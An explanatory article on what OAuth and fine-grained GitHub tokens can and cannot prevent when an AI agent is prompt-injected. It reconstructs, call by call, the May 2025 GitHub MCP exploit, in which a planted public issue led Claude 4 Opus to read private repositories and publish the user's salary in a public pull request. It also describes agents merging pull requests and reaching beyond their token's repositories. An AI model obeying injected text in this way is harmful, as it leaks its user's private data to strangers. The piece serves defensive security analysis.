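# What a Correctly Scoped Token Can and Cannot Prevent When an AI Agent Is Prompt-Injected

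## How tokens authorize an agent, and what prompt injection changes

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads material, chooses a next step and carries it out by calling other software, such as a mailbox, a code host or a payment service. It usually acts for a particular person, whose data those services hold. To show that the person has authorized its requests, the agent usually presents an access token, a credential that a service accepts as proof that its holder may make certain requests on a user's behalf. Engineers designed these tokens before language-model agents existed, for ordinary applications whose behaviour developers had fixed in code. An agent's next step depends on the text it has just read, and a stranger who wants to misuse the agent's access may have written some of that text. The question is which harms a token's limits still prevent when that happens.

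### OAuth, by way of one agent

Many services issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard for letting one application use part of a person's account on another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the earlier practice, in which users gave an outside application their password so it could reach their data. The application stored the password and could do whatever the user could do until the user changed the password, which also cut off every other application. OAuth replaces the password with a token that has limited permissions and expires.

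Take an agent that a user wants to read their repositories (project folders with their full history) on a code-hosting service. OAuth gives names to four parties. The user is the resource owner. The agent application is the client. The service that stores the repositories is the resource server, and the authorization server, which the same company may run, issues the tokens. The usual sequence goes like this:

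1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with the client's own identifier and the scope it wants. A scope is a permission attached to a token that names a kind of action and sometimes the resources it covers. Here it is permission to read repositories.
2. The authorization server confirms the user's identity and asks whether the user agrees. This is the consent step. The server may grant less than the client requested.
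3. If the user consents, the server sends the browser back to the client with a single-use code, for which Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. The user's password never passes through the client.
5. The client attaches the token to each request, and the resource server checks it before answering.

The access token expires, after one hour in Hardt's sample response. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without going back to the user. An agent can therefore work for a long time after the user consents once. The user exercises judgement only at that point, knowing which client is asking and for what scope, but not what specific requests will follow.

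After that, everything rests on the check in step 5. Hardt requires the resource server to make sure that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the resource. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the current guidance for people who build these systems, recommend tying each token to certain actions on certain resources, and they oblige the server to verify the match on every request. The check then amounts to a function with a yes-or-no result:

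allow(token, action, resource) = valid(token) and (action, resource) ∈ scope(token)

Here valid(token) means the token is genuine, unexpired and meant for this server. With a read-only token, allow(token, read, repository A) is true and allow(token, delete, repository A) is false.

The inputs include neither the user's task nor the reason for the request. Suppose the user asked for a summary of repository A and the agent requests repository B. A's documentation may refer to B, or a stranger's text may have told the agent to fetch it. The service receives the same three values in both cases and gives the same answer. An extra field for the reason would not help much, because the agent itself would fill it in.

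### MCP servers

Agents often reach a service through an adapter such as an MCP server, a program that offers the service's functions to the agent as tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Under the 28 July revision of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a protected MCP server acts as the OAuth resource server, and the software that connects the agent to it acts as the OAuth client.

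The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification makes authorization optional and directs servers that communicate over a local channel to take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine they run on. For GitHub, that credential may be a personal access token, which the user creates by hand. The user sets the scope at that point, without a consent screen, and can limit a fine-grained token to chosen repositories and permissions. The service still evaluates the same function on each request.

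### Prompt injection and Hardy's compiler

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. The software developer Simon Willison named it in September 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes part of a visitor's input as a command. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) attributes both attacks to developers combining trusted instructions and untrusted input in one string. A language model receives the user's request, the web page and the email as a single sequence, and it has no reliable way to rank them by source. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone directly persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. A prompt injection attacker may never communicate with the agent directly, and can instead write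 an email or a bug report that the agent will later read.

Models vary widely in how often they comply with injected instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a sandboxed test of 27 models in which the injected request posed as a step that the user's task needed. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models, one of which never attempted it. The figures come from the same author's companion benchmark, the group averages have no confidence intervals, and the test counted attempts rather than completed thefts. Even a low rate offers little protection when an attacker can try again with different wording. Willison makes this point about filters that claim to catch 99% of attacks, because an attacker will keep trying until one gets through.

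Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

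Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have fixed this, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reason to write there. He argued for capabilities, references that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use one supplied by the user for debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply.

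Much of this carries over to an agent. A token replaces the licence and a web service replaces the operating system, and the service again checks only the deputy's authority. One small difference is that the person who ran Hardy's compiler did the damage, whereas the person who runs an injected agent is normally the victim of a third party.

The analogy is weaker for an AI agent because injected text can change the deputy's purpose. The user of Hardy's compiler controlled only a file name. The compiler's two purposes were fixed in its code, so it could have kept them separate if the system had given it the means. If a language model has one capability for a private repository and another for a public page, a stranger's text may lead it to use each as intended while copying the repository's contents to the page. Capabilities would still usefully deny the agent anything for which nobody gave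 it a reference, but they cannot make the model keep its user's intentions separate from a stranger's.

For this reason Mellafe Zuvic treats the model as an untrusted parser, whose output is only a proposal. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), who work for the security vendor VotalAI, take a similar approach in *Delegation Without Trust*. They describe the confused deputy among agents this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." They ask that an agent be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, even when an attacker fully controls its output. An agent that meets this demanding standard can still do damage within its delegated authority.

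### Stolen tokens, refused requests and permitted misuse

Suppose the user has since given the repository agent permission to comment on issues, the discussion threads where people report bugs and ask questions. Three different things can now go wrong, and OAuth defends against some of them better than others.

An attacker may steal the token. Say the agent's software writes it to a log file, and the attacker copies it and sends requests from another computer. In its simplest form an access token works for anyone who holds it, like cash, and Hardt notes that the standard gives the resource server no method of confirming that the client presenting a token is the one that received it. OAuth has since acquired better answers to theft:

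- Audience restriction ties a token to one resource server, so that any other server refuses it. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes this compulsory. Clients must name the server they want a token for, and a server must confirm that each token was meant for it.
- Short lifetimes reduce the time in which a copied token is of any use.
- Proof of possession ties the token to a cryptographic key that the client keeps. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one version, published in 2023. The client signs a small record for every request, covering the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who has the token but not the key cannot produce the signature.

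An out-of-scope request is one that the token does not permit, so the service refuses it. For example, injected text might tell the repository agent to delete a repository. If the agent tries, the service refuses because the token grants only read and comment permissions. The wording of the injected text makes no difference, because the service never processes it. This protection holds even if the model is completely hijacked, provided the agent has no other, broader credential, and it is the strongest argument for narrow scopes.

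Within-scope misuse is a request that the token permits but that serves an attacker instead of the user's task. For example, a user asks the agent to answer open questions in the issues. Text that a stranger planted in one issue causes the agent to reply under the user's name, recommending that people install software the stranger controls. The token covers commenting, so `allow` returns true and the service publishes the comment.

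None of the defences against theft prevents this last case, because the request meets every condition they check. The legitimate client sent it from its usual machine, to the server the token was meant for, before the token expired, and signed it with the right key. A short token lifetime limits how long a hijacked session can continue, but posting one comment takes only a second.

Existing standards describe a similar problem. Fett and colleagues discuss an attacker who runs a hostile script inside a client in the browser and uses the token "indirectly through the client". They say there is most likely no feasible defence at their layer except keeping such scripts out, and they declare the threat out of scope. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that binding a token to a key stops being effective once an attacker has corrupted the client software and can reach the key. Prompt injection puts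 an attacker in much the same position inside the client, without any need to steal the key or run code. Web developers have established techniques for separating a page's code from its data, but there is no equally dependable technique for a language model.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the protocol's July 2026 revision as a security-hardening pass that turned lessons from audience confusion and confused-deputy failures into firm requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi compared that revision with their own list of threats. They concluded that its audience restriction partly protects against stolen tokens, but that by default the revision gives no protection against an agent manipulated by injected content. They read the specification and did not test running servers, and they sell a product in this area, but the argument above leads to the same conclusion.

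### Willison's three conditions for data theft

Within-scope misuse is any harm that the permissions allow. Data theft is the kind with the clearest preconditions, and *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three: the agent can read private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it has an exfiltration channel. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have supplied. An exfiltration channel is any way for data the agent has read to reach a place where the attacker can see it. An agent that meets all three conditions is vulnerable to data theft, and removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

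The conditions apply to the agent with all its tools, not to any single token. An agent might read private files through one MCP server, read a stranger's email through another, and post to the web through a third, using a correctly audience-restricted token for each. The restriction makes each token valid only at its own server, but the data passes through the model's context, where no token check applies. Willison complains that MCP encourages users to combine servers freely and so leaves them to notice when a combination meets all the conditions.

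The channel for sending data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove, but such channels are easy to miss. Loading an image can leak data, because the image's address can carry it to whoever runs the host server. Vendors respond with lists of approved addresses, but the lists have gaps. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a September 2025 case in which Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and showed that Salesforce's agent would send customers' contact details there.

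Removing one of the three conditions protects only against data theft. Hostile text alone can cause harm if the agent can delete files or move money, as Willison points out, and the planted comment in the repository example leaked nothing. For data theft, the three conditions are a quick test of any installation, and a single program sometimes meets all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues that anyone may file, read private repositories and publish changes to public ones. In May 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs showed that this combination allowed an attacker to steal private data.

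## The GitHub MCP server exploit of May 2025, call by call

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a Zurich company that makes security software for AI agents, published a working attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an outsider with an ordinary GitHub account and no access to a user's private repositories got the user's own agent to publish information from them. The attack took only a handful of calls, so each one can be compared with the permission that allowed it.

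### The account, the issue and the request

Anyone can read a public GitHub repository and, by default, open an issue in it. Only the owner and people the owner has given access can see a private one. Many developers have both kinds under one account, and Milanta and Beurer-Kellner recreated that situation. Their demonstration account had a public repository called pacman, with a simple version of the arcade game, and several private ones with personal projects and sensitive details about the account's supposed owner.

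The owner was using Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app for its Claude models. The app was connected to GitHub's MCP server, which offers tools for reading issues and files, changing files and opening pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to change a repository, and in a public repository anyone can read and discuss it before the owner accepts or rejects it. The server already had more than 14,000 stars, which GitHub users give projects to bookmark them. *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, an article on the developer news site DevClass, gives the server's version at the time as 0.4.0, still in preview.

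The researchers played the attacker and opened one issue in pacman. They wrote it as a friendly suggestion that the project's author deserved more recognition in the README, the repository's introductory page. Acting on it required gathering information about the author from the author's other repositories, and the researchers included an assurance that the author would not mind. The whole issue was ordinary prose, visible to anyone who opened it.

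The user then made a harmless request. In Invariant's general description, the user asks the agent to look at the open issues. But *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the AI Incident Database's copy of the report, shows that the request in the demonstration told the agent to look at pacman's issues "and address them". The extra words matter because addressing an issue usually means changing some files and opening a pull request.

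Programmers argued over this in *GitHub MCP exploited*, the Hacker News discussion of the report. One commenter said the user had explicitly told the agent to read strangers' text, act on it and publish the result, so calling this a vulnerability was overblown. Another answered that a request to summarize the day's bug reports would have been enough, since the injected text could supply everything else. That is a fair account of what prompt injection can do, and Invariant assumes it in its general description, but the published run only shows the attack working with the wider request.

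### The agent's calls

According to Invariant, the agent went through the issues until it came to the planted one, fetched private data into its context, and put that data into a new pull request in pacman. Here is the same run as separate requests to GitHub, with the permissions that a fine-grained token would need:

| Call | Permission it needs | What GitHub checks | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|---|
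| List the issues in pacman | Read issues in pacman | Whether the token is valid and covers reading issues there | The repository is public and belongs to the user |
| Read the planted issue | Read issues in pacman | Whether the token is valid and covers reading issues there | The user may read every issue in pacman, whoever wrote it |
| Look up the user's other repositories | Read metadata (names and basic facts) for each repository | Which repositories the token covers | The token covers the private repositories, so GitHub includes them |
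| Read files in the private repositories | Read contents of each private repository | Whether the token is valid and covers reading files there | The user owns these repositories and gave the token access to them |
| Create a branch in pacman and commit the new text | Write contents in pacman | Whether the token is valid and covers changing files there | The user may change pacman, and the origin of the text plays no part in the check |
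| Open a pull request in pacman | Write pull requests in pacman | Whether the token is valid and covers opening pull requests there | The user may open pull requests in pacman, and GitHub shows them to everyone because the repository is public |

The lookup and the branch are inferences from the result. The agent could not have published the names of private repositories without finding them first, and a pull request requires a branch (a parallel version of the files) with at least one commit (a saved change) on it. Reading the planted issue may not have needed a separate call. Arora notes in *Exfil through an approved tool*, a write-up of the attack for a small security project, that the tool for listing issues returned the malicious issue's text as the attacker had written it.

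All six calls satisfy the `allow` function from the previous section, which takes only the token, the action and the resource. The agent would have made most of them in a run without an injection. If a stranger had reported a spelling mistake in the README, it would have listed the issues, read the report, created a branch, committed the correction and opened a pull request. Only the search through the user's other repositories, the reading of private files and the content of the commit fell outside the task. GitHub would have refused the private reads if the token had been limited to pacman, but this user's token allowed them, which makes them within-scope misuse.

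The theft depends on a relation between calls. If c₁ to c₆ are the calls in order, then data leaves a private repository when, for some i < j, three things hold together:

reads_private(cᵢ) and writes_public(cⱼ) and content(cⱼ) depends on result(cᵢ)

GitHub checks permissions one call at a time, and no single call meets this condition. GitHub knows which repositories are private, so in principle it could notice a private read followed by a public write. But it has no record of whether the written text came from the private read, because any copying happened in the model's context, outside GitHub's systems. A developer who reads a private library in the morning and fixes a public tool in the afternoon with the same token meets the first two parts of the condition without leaking anything.

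The agent's pull request exposed the user's salary, their plan to move to South America, and the names of private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, a report on the German technology news site heise, points out that the README did not change, since a pull request only proposes a change. But the pull request was public as soon as the agent opened it, so the attacker could read the private information there even if the owner rejected it a minute later.

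Willison noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server met all three of his conditions for data theft. In the demonstration, a single token also covered all three.

### A personal access token, and why OAuth would have given the same result

Invariant's report does not name the kind of credential used in the demonstration, but the circumstances point to a personal access token. GitHub's instructions for running the server locally list such a token as a prerequisite and advise users to "enable the permissions that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools". The instructions for version 1.4.0, a later release than the 0.4.0 that DevClass mentions, use the same wording. Docker, whose software can run the server, published an account of the attack called *MCP Horror Stories*, which also shows a personal access token between the agent and GitHub. This is weak confirmation, because Docker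 may have assumed the usual arrangement.

Whatever its type, the token must have allowed at least reading the private repositories, changing files in pacman, and opening pull requests there. GitHub's older "classic" tokens cannot be limited to chosen repositories, so a classic token that can read one private repository can read all of the user's. A fine-grained token would also have worked if the user had given it access to every repository. Beurer-Kellner agreed in the *GitHub MCP exploited* thread that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, and explained that people want general agents without having to grant access one repository at a time.

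The attacker never held this token. GitHub recommends that users store it in an environment variable, a setting on their own machine. The MCP server reads the token from there and attaches it to the requests it sends to GitHub. The model receives only the tools and their results. The defences against stolen tokens would therefore have changed nothing in the table.

The user would have issued an OAuth grant through a consent screen instead of a settings page, but GitHub makes the same kind of check for either credential. It identifies the account behind the token, finds the permissions attached to it, and compares them with the requested action and repository. If the user had granted read and write access to all repositories through OAuth, each of the six requests would have passed for the same reason. The agent's access would still have depended on what the user's account could reach, which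 is how heise explains the leak.

heise goes on to criticize the Model Context Protocol itself, which at that time put session identifiers into web addresses and gave poor guidance on authentication. Those were real weaknesses for servers on the open internet. They had no bearing on this attack, in which GitHub identified the right user correctly every time.

### The user's chance to refuse

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, a check that does not depend on the token. Invariant reports that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching what the agent does, but it gives no figure, and DevClass describes this as something the researchers suspect. The claim is still plausible. DevClass points out that the protocol's specification calls for a human to approve tool calls, but heavy users of agents face so many requests that checking them all becomes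 a burden, which it calls confirmation fatigue.

Only the user knew what the task was, so these approval prompts matter more than their reputation suggests. If the user had read each one, the request to list issues would have looked normal. But the request to read a private repository would have named a project unrelated to pacman, and the commit and pull request would have contained the user's own salary in text about to be made public. A careful reader would have had several chances to stop the theft, and DevClass reports that developers can avoid the problem by checking and approving actions with care.

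How much confirmation prompts help depends on why people use agents. Some calls look odd even in a run with no injection. An agent repairing a public tool may have a good reason to open a private library that shares code with the tool, and the prompt shows the proposed call but doesn't prove the reason for it. A user who has approved thirty reasonable requests is unlikely to study the next one. Choosing "Always Allow" puts the user back in the position of someone issuing a token, because they approve kinds of calls in advance without knowing what the later calls will contain.

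The arrangement also assumes that someone is there to answer. In the Hacker News discussion, one participant understood the purpose of such a set-up as having Claude answer issues with pull requests while the user slept. The same participant suggested a private review step before the agent's pull requests become public. The user would then have to check only when data is about to leave, instead of answering a prompt for every read, but would still need to notice a private fact in what might be a long list of changes.

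### Why Claude 4 Opus complied

The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, which Invariant describes as very recent and "highly aligned and secure", meaning that its maker had trained it extensively to act in its users' interests and refuse harmful requests. It still followed what the researchers call a relatively simplistic injection. They say many off-the-shelf prompt-injection detectors also miss this attack, but they don't name or count the detectors.

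Their explanation is that training cannot anticipate the security needs of every place where people will use a model. Reading a user's own files and adding a paragraph about the author to a README are ordinary work for a coding agent, and many developers publish their biography and a list of their projects. These actions were harmful here because the user considered the information private and the README was public. The only statement about the user's wishes in the agent's context was the attacker's assurance that the author did not mind. To refuse, the model would have had to disregard that assurance because of who wrote it.

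A rule against following instructions found in issues would not have solved the problem either, because the user had asked the agent to deal with the issues, and issues are often requests to do something. One Hacker News commenter remarked that this kind of work inherently means taking instructions from untrusted data. The agent has to accept a stranger's request to fix a spelling mistake but refuse a stranger's request to publish a salary, even though both arrive as issues.

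The demonstration reports one successful run with one model, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would succeed with that model or any other. Invariant also states that the problem affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. This is a sound inference about exposure, since the tools and permissions would be the same. But the wide differences that Mellafe Zuvic measured between models suggest that some would comply more often than others.

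A single run does not show all of an attacker's advantages. A commenter in the *GitHub MCP exploited* thread compared the situation with tricking human employees, who differ from one another and can learn from earlier attempts. Only a few flagship models are in wide use, and each conversation starts afresh. An attacker who finds wording that works against a model at one company can therefore expect it to work fairly well against the same model at another, and can test many versions beforehand without alerting anyone.

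### Toxic agent flows, and what GitHub could have patched

Invariant introduced the term "toxic agent flow" for the use of indirect prompt injection to trigger a malicious sequence of tool calls. The injection is indirect because the hostile text reaches the agent through material it retrieves. The term is broader than Willison's three conditions, which concern only data theft, because a toxic flow might instead end in the agent running harmful code. Invariant says the GitHub flow was one of the first its automated scanner found.

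The company contrasts this with tool poisoning, an earlier type of attack in which the MCP tools themselves are compromised. A user can avoid poisoned tools by installing only trustworthy ones. The user in the GitHub case had done so, since the tools came from GitHub and worked correctly. The hostile text arrived in data that one of them returned.

On this basis Invariant called the fault architectural. It said that the server's code contained no flaw, that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by patching its server, and that the remedy had to cover the whole agent system. The table supports much of this argument. GitHub's server receives a series of valid requests, and the step that turns them into a theft takes place in the model. A user's agent may also have tools outside GitHub. If it had read the salary in a mailbox and published it through the same pull request, GitHub would have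 had no private read to connect with the public write.

Some commenters on Hacker News rejected this and blamed GitHub's server, saying it should never have let one agent move between private and public repositories. Another asked how the server could detect that two separate calls were related. A third suggested a smaller change, in which the server could ask the user to confirm whenever a model tries to write to a public repository.

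The critics have a point. A server that handles all of an agent's GitHub calls can record that it has returned private files, which requires no access to the model's internals. It could then hold back writes to public repositories until the user confirms them. Invariant's suggested rule, one repository per session, uses the same kind of information, although the company enforces it in a separate layer between the agent and its tools. A rule like this would sometimes block the developer with the private library and the public tool, and it would miss anything the agent had read elsewhere. Invariant was right that GitHub could not fix the problem completely, but it did not show that GitHub could do nothing useful on its side.

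Inspecting the outgoing text is hard. GitHub holds the private files and receives the pull request, so it could in theory compare the two. Arora's tool, Herkos, attempts something similar by blocking calls that contain lines copied from certain repositories, but Arora concedes that it would be partial protection at best. This attack leaked a few names and facts, which a model can express in new words. Passwords and access keys are easier to recognize because of their format. GitHub (2025) added a check for them in public repositories that August, but says it does not stop leaks of other data.

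The conditions for this attack also exist on other code hosts and other kinds of server. Invariant mentions a vulnerability that the firm Legit Security had recently reported in GitLab Duo, the AI assistant of a rival code host. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (September 2025), a large survey of MCP servers, looks for tools that an attacker could use to bring in hostile text, collect private data or disclose it. It finds at least one such tool in 27.2% of servers, and all three abilities in nearly every category of server. Project-management servers can bring in hostile text through shared tasks and documents, while servers that run commands can both collect data and send it out. Having one exploitable tool is far from a completed theft, since an attacker would often need to find a user who had combined several servers.

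### Disclosure, and the company's interest in the problem

The exploit was a demonstration in which Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up the repositories, planted the issue and prompted the agent. They reported no theft from a real user, but called the vulnerability critical. heise called the work a proof of concept that assumes some recklessness by the user, though it considered such recklessness "probably not too far-fetched". DevClass judged that everything was working as designed, but that the attack was easy to carry out and potentially very harmful.

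Sceptics on Hacker News asked why anyone should call it an exploit when the user had given the agent access to private repositories and the agent had used it. Others replied that the person who granted the access was not the person who benefited from it. This makes it a confused-deputy attack and more than a careless setting. The attacker could write in a public repository but had no right to read a private one, and the agent used the user's access to read it for them. Willison, in the same discussion, also doubted that the danger was obvious to most people who connect such tools.

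Arora found no entry for the attack in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. That fits Invariant's view that the server contained no bug to fix. Arora also found no official response from GitHub, and reports that someone who filed a reproduction of the attack in August 2025 received no official reply before the issue went stale. These findings come from one person's search, so they are weak evidence of how GitHub reacted internally.

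Invariant had a commercial interest in the subject. Its report recommends two Invariant products, Guardrails (which applies rules to an agent's tool calls) and MCP-scan (which monitors traffic between agents and MCP servers), and invites readers to join an early-access programme. DevClass noted that such tools are not a complete fix. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the report's use of the word "critical", its unquantified remarks about users and detectors, and its choice of remedies. The sequence of calls is less in doubt, because Beurer-Kellner posted links to the malicious issue, the agent's response and a full trace of the Claude session, so readers could check the run themselves.

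## What a narrower token would have changed

Soon after Invariant's report appeared, a commenter on Hacker News objected that the attack depended on a badly chosen token. The commenter argued that if the user had made a fine-grained token for the one repository they were working on, the agent would have had no private files to leak. The commenter also thought a token for the whole account was dangerous to create in any case, and worse to give to a language model.

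We can test this by going through the six calls again with a different token each time. Invariant published only one run, so the results below are deductions from GitHub's rules and from users' reports of how GitHub behaves. They assume the worst case, in which the agent follows the planted issue completely and tries every call. As in the demonstration, one account owns pacman and all the private repositories. The agent has no tools outside GitHub. Unless the table lists different permissions, the token can read issues and can read and write files and pull requests.

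| Token | Does the May leak succeed? | Damage still possible | Legitimate tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, with the "repo" scope | Yes | Reading and changing any repository the user can, including an employer's | Almost none |
| Fine-grained, all repositories | Yes | Reading and changing every repository in the account | Work across several organizations, and contributions to strangers' projects |
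| Fine-grained, pacman only | No, because GitHub refuses the private reads | Harmful changes to pacman | Anything that needs private code |
| Fine-grained, all repositories, read-only | Not through a pull request, but perhaps through a public issue | Private files still reach the model | Fixing code and proposing changes |
| Two tokens held by one agent (pacman read and write, private repositories read-only) | Yes | Harmful changes to pacman, and leaks of any private file | Changing private repositories |
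| The same two tokens in separate sessions | No, if nothing carries data between the sessions | Harmful changes to pacman | Tasks that need both kinds of repository at once |
| Short-lived, all repositories | Yes | Everything the scope allows, while the session lasts | None beyond those the scope rules out |
| Sender-constrained, all repositories | Yes | Everything the scope allows, through the agent | None beyond those the scope rules out |

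### Where the objection holds

A classic token would have given the attacker more access than the demonstration used. When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained tokens, it said that classic tokens open every repository and organization the user can access and give organization owners no control or visibility. A stranger's issue in a hobby project could therefore lead an agent to an employer's code. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, organizations can now restrict classic tokens, and a fine-grained token works for only one owner, a user or an organization. A fine-grained token made for the personal account would not reach the employer's private code, even with "all repositories" selected. That token would not have stopped the May demonstration, because the personal account owned all the repositories involved.

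With a token for pacman alone, the agent would still list the issues and read the planted one. Its lookup would find pacman and other public repositories but no private ones, and GitHub would refuse to let it open private files. The agent could still open a pull request about the author, but it would contain only what was already public. The commenter was right about this case, and nobody would have had to change the model, the protocol or the server. Formal's *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks* reaches the same conclusion, even though Formal sells access controls meant to go beyond GitHub's own.

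The token limits only what the agent can fetch from GitHub. If the user had pasted part of a private file into the conversation, the agent could still have published it in pacman.

The attacker could also do harm inside pacman. Formal describes a bot that reviews code, commits a fix and opens a pull request, which requires write permission on both files and pull requests. GitHub's write permission for files also covers merging, the step that accepts a proposed change into the project, and Formal found no way to grant one without the other. It gave Claude such a token and reports that Claude was able to merge an open pull request. So a stranger's issue might lead an agent to propose harmful code and then merge it, and anyone who downloaded the game afterwards would receive that code. Formal's proxy, a program between the MCP server and GitHub that checks each request, blocked the merge but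 still allowed new pull requests.

### Read-only tokens and public issues

If the token can read every repository but write to none, GitHub refuses the commit and the pull request. The agent has already read the private files by then, so they stay private only if it has no other way to send them out. There is some evidence that a read-only token leaves it a way to do so within GitHub, although it shouldn't.

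GitHub states in its developer reference that any user who can read a repository can create an issue in it, but also that a fine-grained token needs write permission for issues to do so. The two statements imply different results for a read-only token on a public repository. In *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, a discussion on GitHub's community forum (PAT stands for personal access token), a user reports creating an issue in a public repository with a token that had only read permission for issues. Two people replied that they had seen the same behaviour, but GitHub did not confirm it in the discussion.

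The developer Pyry Haulos describes a similar result with another kind of token in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*. He builds Airut, a system for giving tasks to a coding agent by email or Slack, and he had the agent test the system's defences every night. The agent's token covered two repositories, but the agent opened an issue in a third, which was public. Haulos attributes this to GitHub's general rule that any logged-in account may open issues in any public repository.

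These reports come from a few users, and GitHub's list of required permissions contradicts them, so the table has "perhaps" in that row. But they are specific enough that nobody should rely on a read-only token to prevent private data from leaking.

They also matter when the single repository is private, a case the Hacker News commenter did not consider. According to GitHub's instructions, fine-grained tokens always include read access to all public repositories. An agent with a token for one private repository can therefore read a stranger's text in a public issue as well as the private code. If it can also open public issues, it meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, even with this narrow token. A token for one repository would have protected the user in May because that repository, pacman, contained no secrets.

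### One list of permissions for every repository

Suppose pacman depends on a private library, and pacman's owner wants the agent to change pacman but only read the library. GitHub's documentation suggests that no single fine-grained token can grant both permissions. The user picks one owner, then selects repositories, then sets one list of permissions. In *Personal access tokens*, part of GitHub's reference for programmers, the record of a token request also has one repository selection and one set of repository permissions. GitHub does not say outright that permissions cannot differ between selected repositories, but neither the form nor the record has a place for separate permissions.

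A user who selects both repositories and allows writing therefore also gives the agent write access to the private library. An attacker who controls the agent could then alter private code as well as leak it. If the user allows only reading, the agent can't fix pacman.

Two tokens would solve this, one with write access to pacman and one with read access to the library. The usual Claude Desktop configuration, which Formal reproduces, has room for one token, so the user would probably have to run two copies of the MCP server. GitHub would refuse to change the library with either token. But an agent connected to both servers could still leak the library by reading it with one token and publishing its contents in pacman with the other. The same leak would be possible if GitHub let one token hold different permissions for different repositories, because the leak needs only the read and write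 access that the user meant to allow.

Separate sessions do stop the attack. In the pacman session, the planted issue can contain instructions to fetch private files, but the agent's token can't reach them. In the library session, the agent can reach the files but has no reason to open pacman's issues. This works only if the sessions share no notes or folder through which text could pass between them. The library token can still read public issues, so the user shouldn't give that session tasks that involve them.

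When a bug in pacman comes from the private library, the separation makes more work for the user, who has to carry the explanation from one session to the other and decide which details can become public.

### Expiry dates, keys and the user's own limits

GitHub already issues short-lived tokens to GitHub Apps, which are integrations that an account owner registers and installs with their own permissions. These tokens expire after an hour, and the app can limit them to chosen repositories, according to AprovanLabs' *Create an installation access token for an app*, a copy of GitHub's description. An agent would probably finish the six calls in a few minutes. A much longer session could continue because GitHub provides software that generates a new token when the old one expires.

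The sender-constrained row represents proof of possession, the defence against token theft that Fett and colleagues specified. The row is hypothetical because ordinary GitHub personal access tokens lack this protection, and GitHub warns users to treat them like passwords. Proof of possession would have changed nothing in May, because the attacker never held the token.

Haulos's system has a comparable protection. The agent gets only a stand-in credential, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real token, so an attacker who steals the stand-in can't use it elsewhere. The agent still opened its issue in the third repository, because the proxy attached the real token to the request.

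As another safeguard, when a GitHub App acts for a user, GitHub accepts a request only if both the app and the user have the necessary permission, so the app cannot give the user more access than they already had. This would have helped in the Tymshare incident, where the compiler could write to a file that its user could not. It would not have helped in May, because the victim was the user, who already had every permission the agent used.

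### Why no scope can forbid the sequence

The leaks in the table go through for the same reason. Write allow(token, c) for the check on a call c, meaning its action and resource together. A service that judges each request alone permits a whole run under this condition:

permitted(c₁, …, cₙ) = allow(token, c₁) and … and allow(token, cₙ)

The argument then goes as follows:

1. One of the user's legitimate tasks needs r, a read of private data. A token that serves this task must allow r.
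2. Another legitimate task needs w, a write to a public place. A token that serves this task must allow w.
3. If one token serves both tasks, it allows r and it allows w. By the formula it also allows the run r, w.
4. If the text in w comes from the result of r, that run is a leak.
5. The only way to forbid the run by changing the scope is to remove r or w, and then one of the two tasks fails.

Finer GitHub permissions can make r or w smaller, and sometimes this is enough. An agent that only sorts bug reports might need permission to choose one of five labels, and a label can carry very little of a private file. But a task such as fixing code or answering a question requires free text, which can carry anything the model has read, however finely GitHub divides its permissions.

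To permit both tasks and forbid the leak, the check needs to take account of earlier calls:

permit(token, cⱼ, history), where history = c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁

The history can be a single yes-or-no value recording whether the session has read private data. That is enough for the kind of server-side rule already described, which holds back public writes after a private read. Some commenters on Hacker News proposed marking whole sessions this way, and doing so would have stopped the May leak at the commit.

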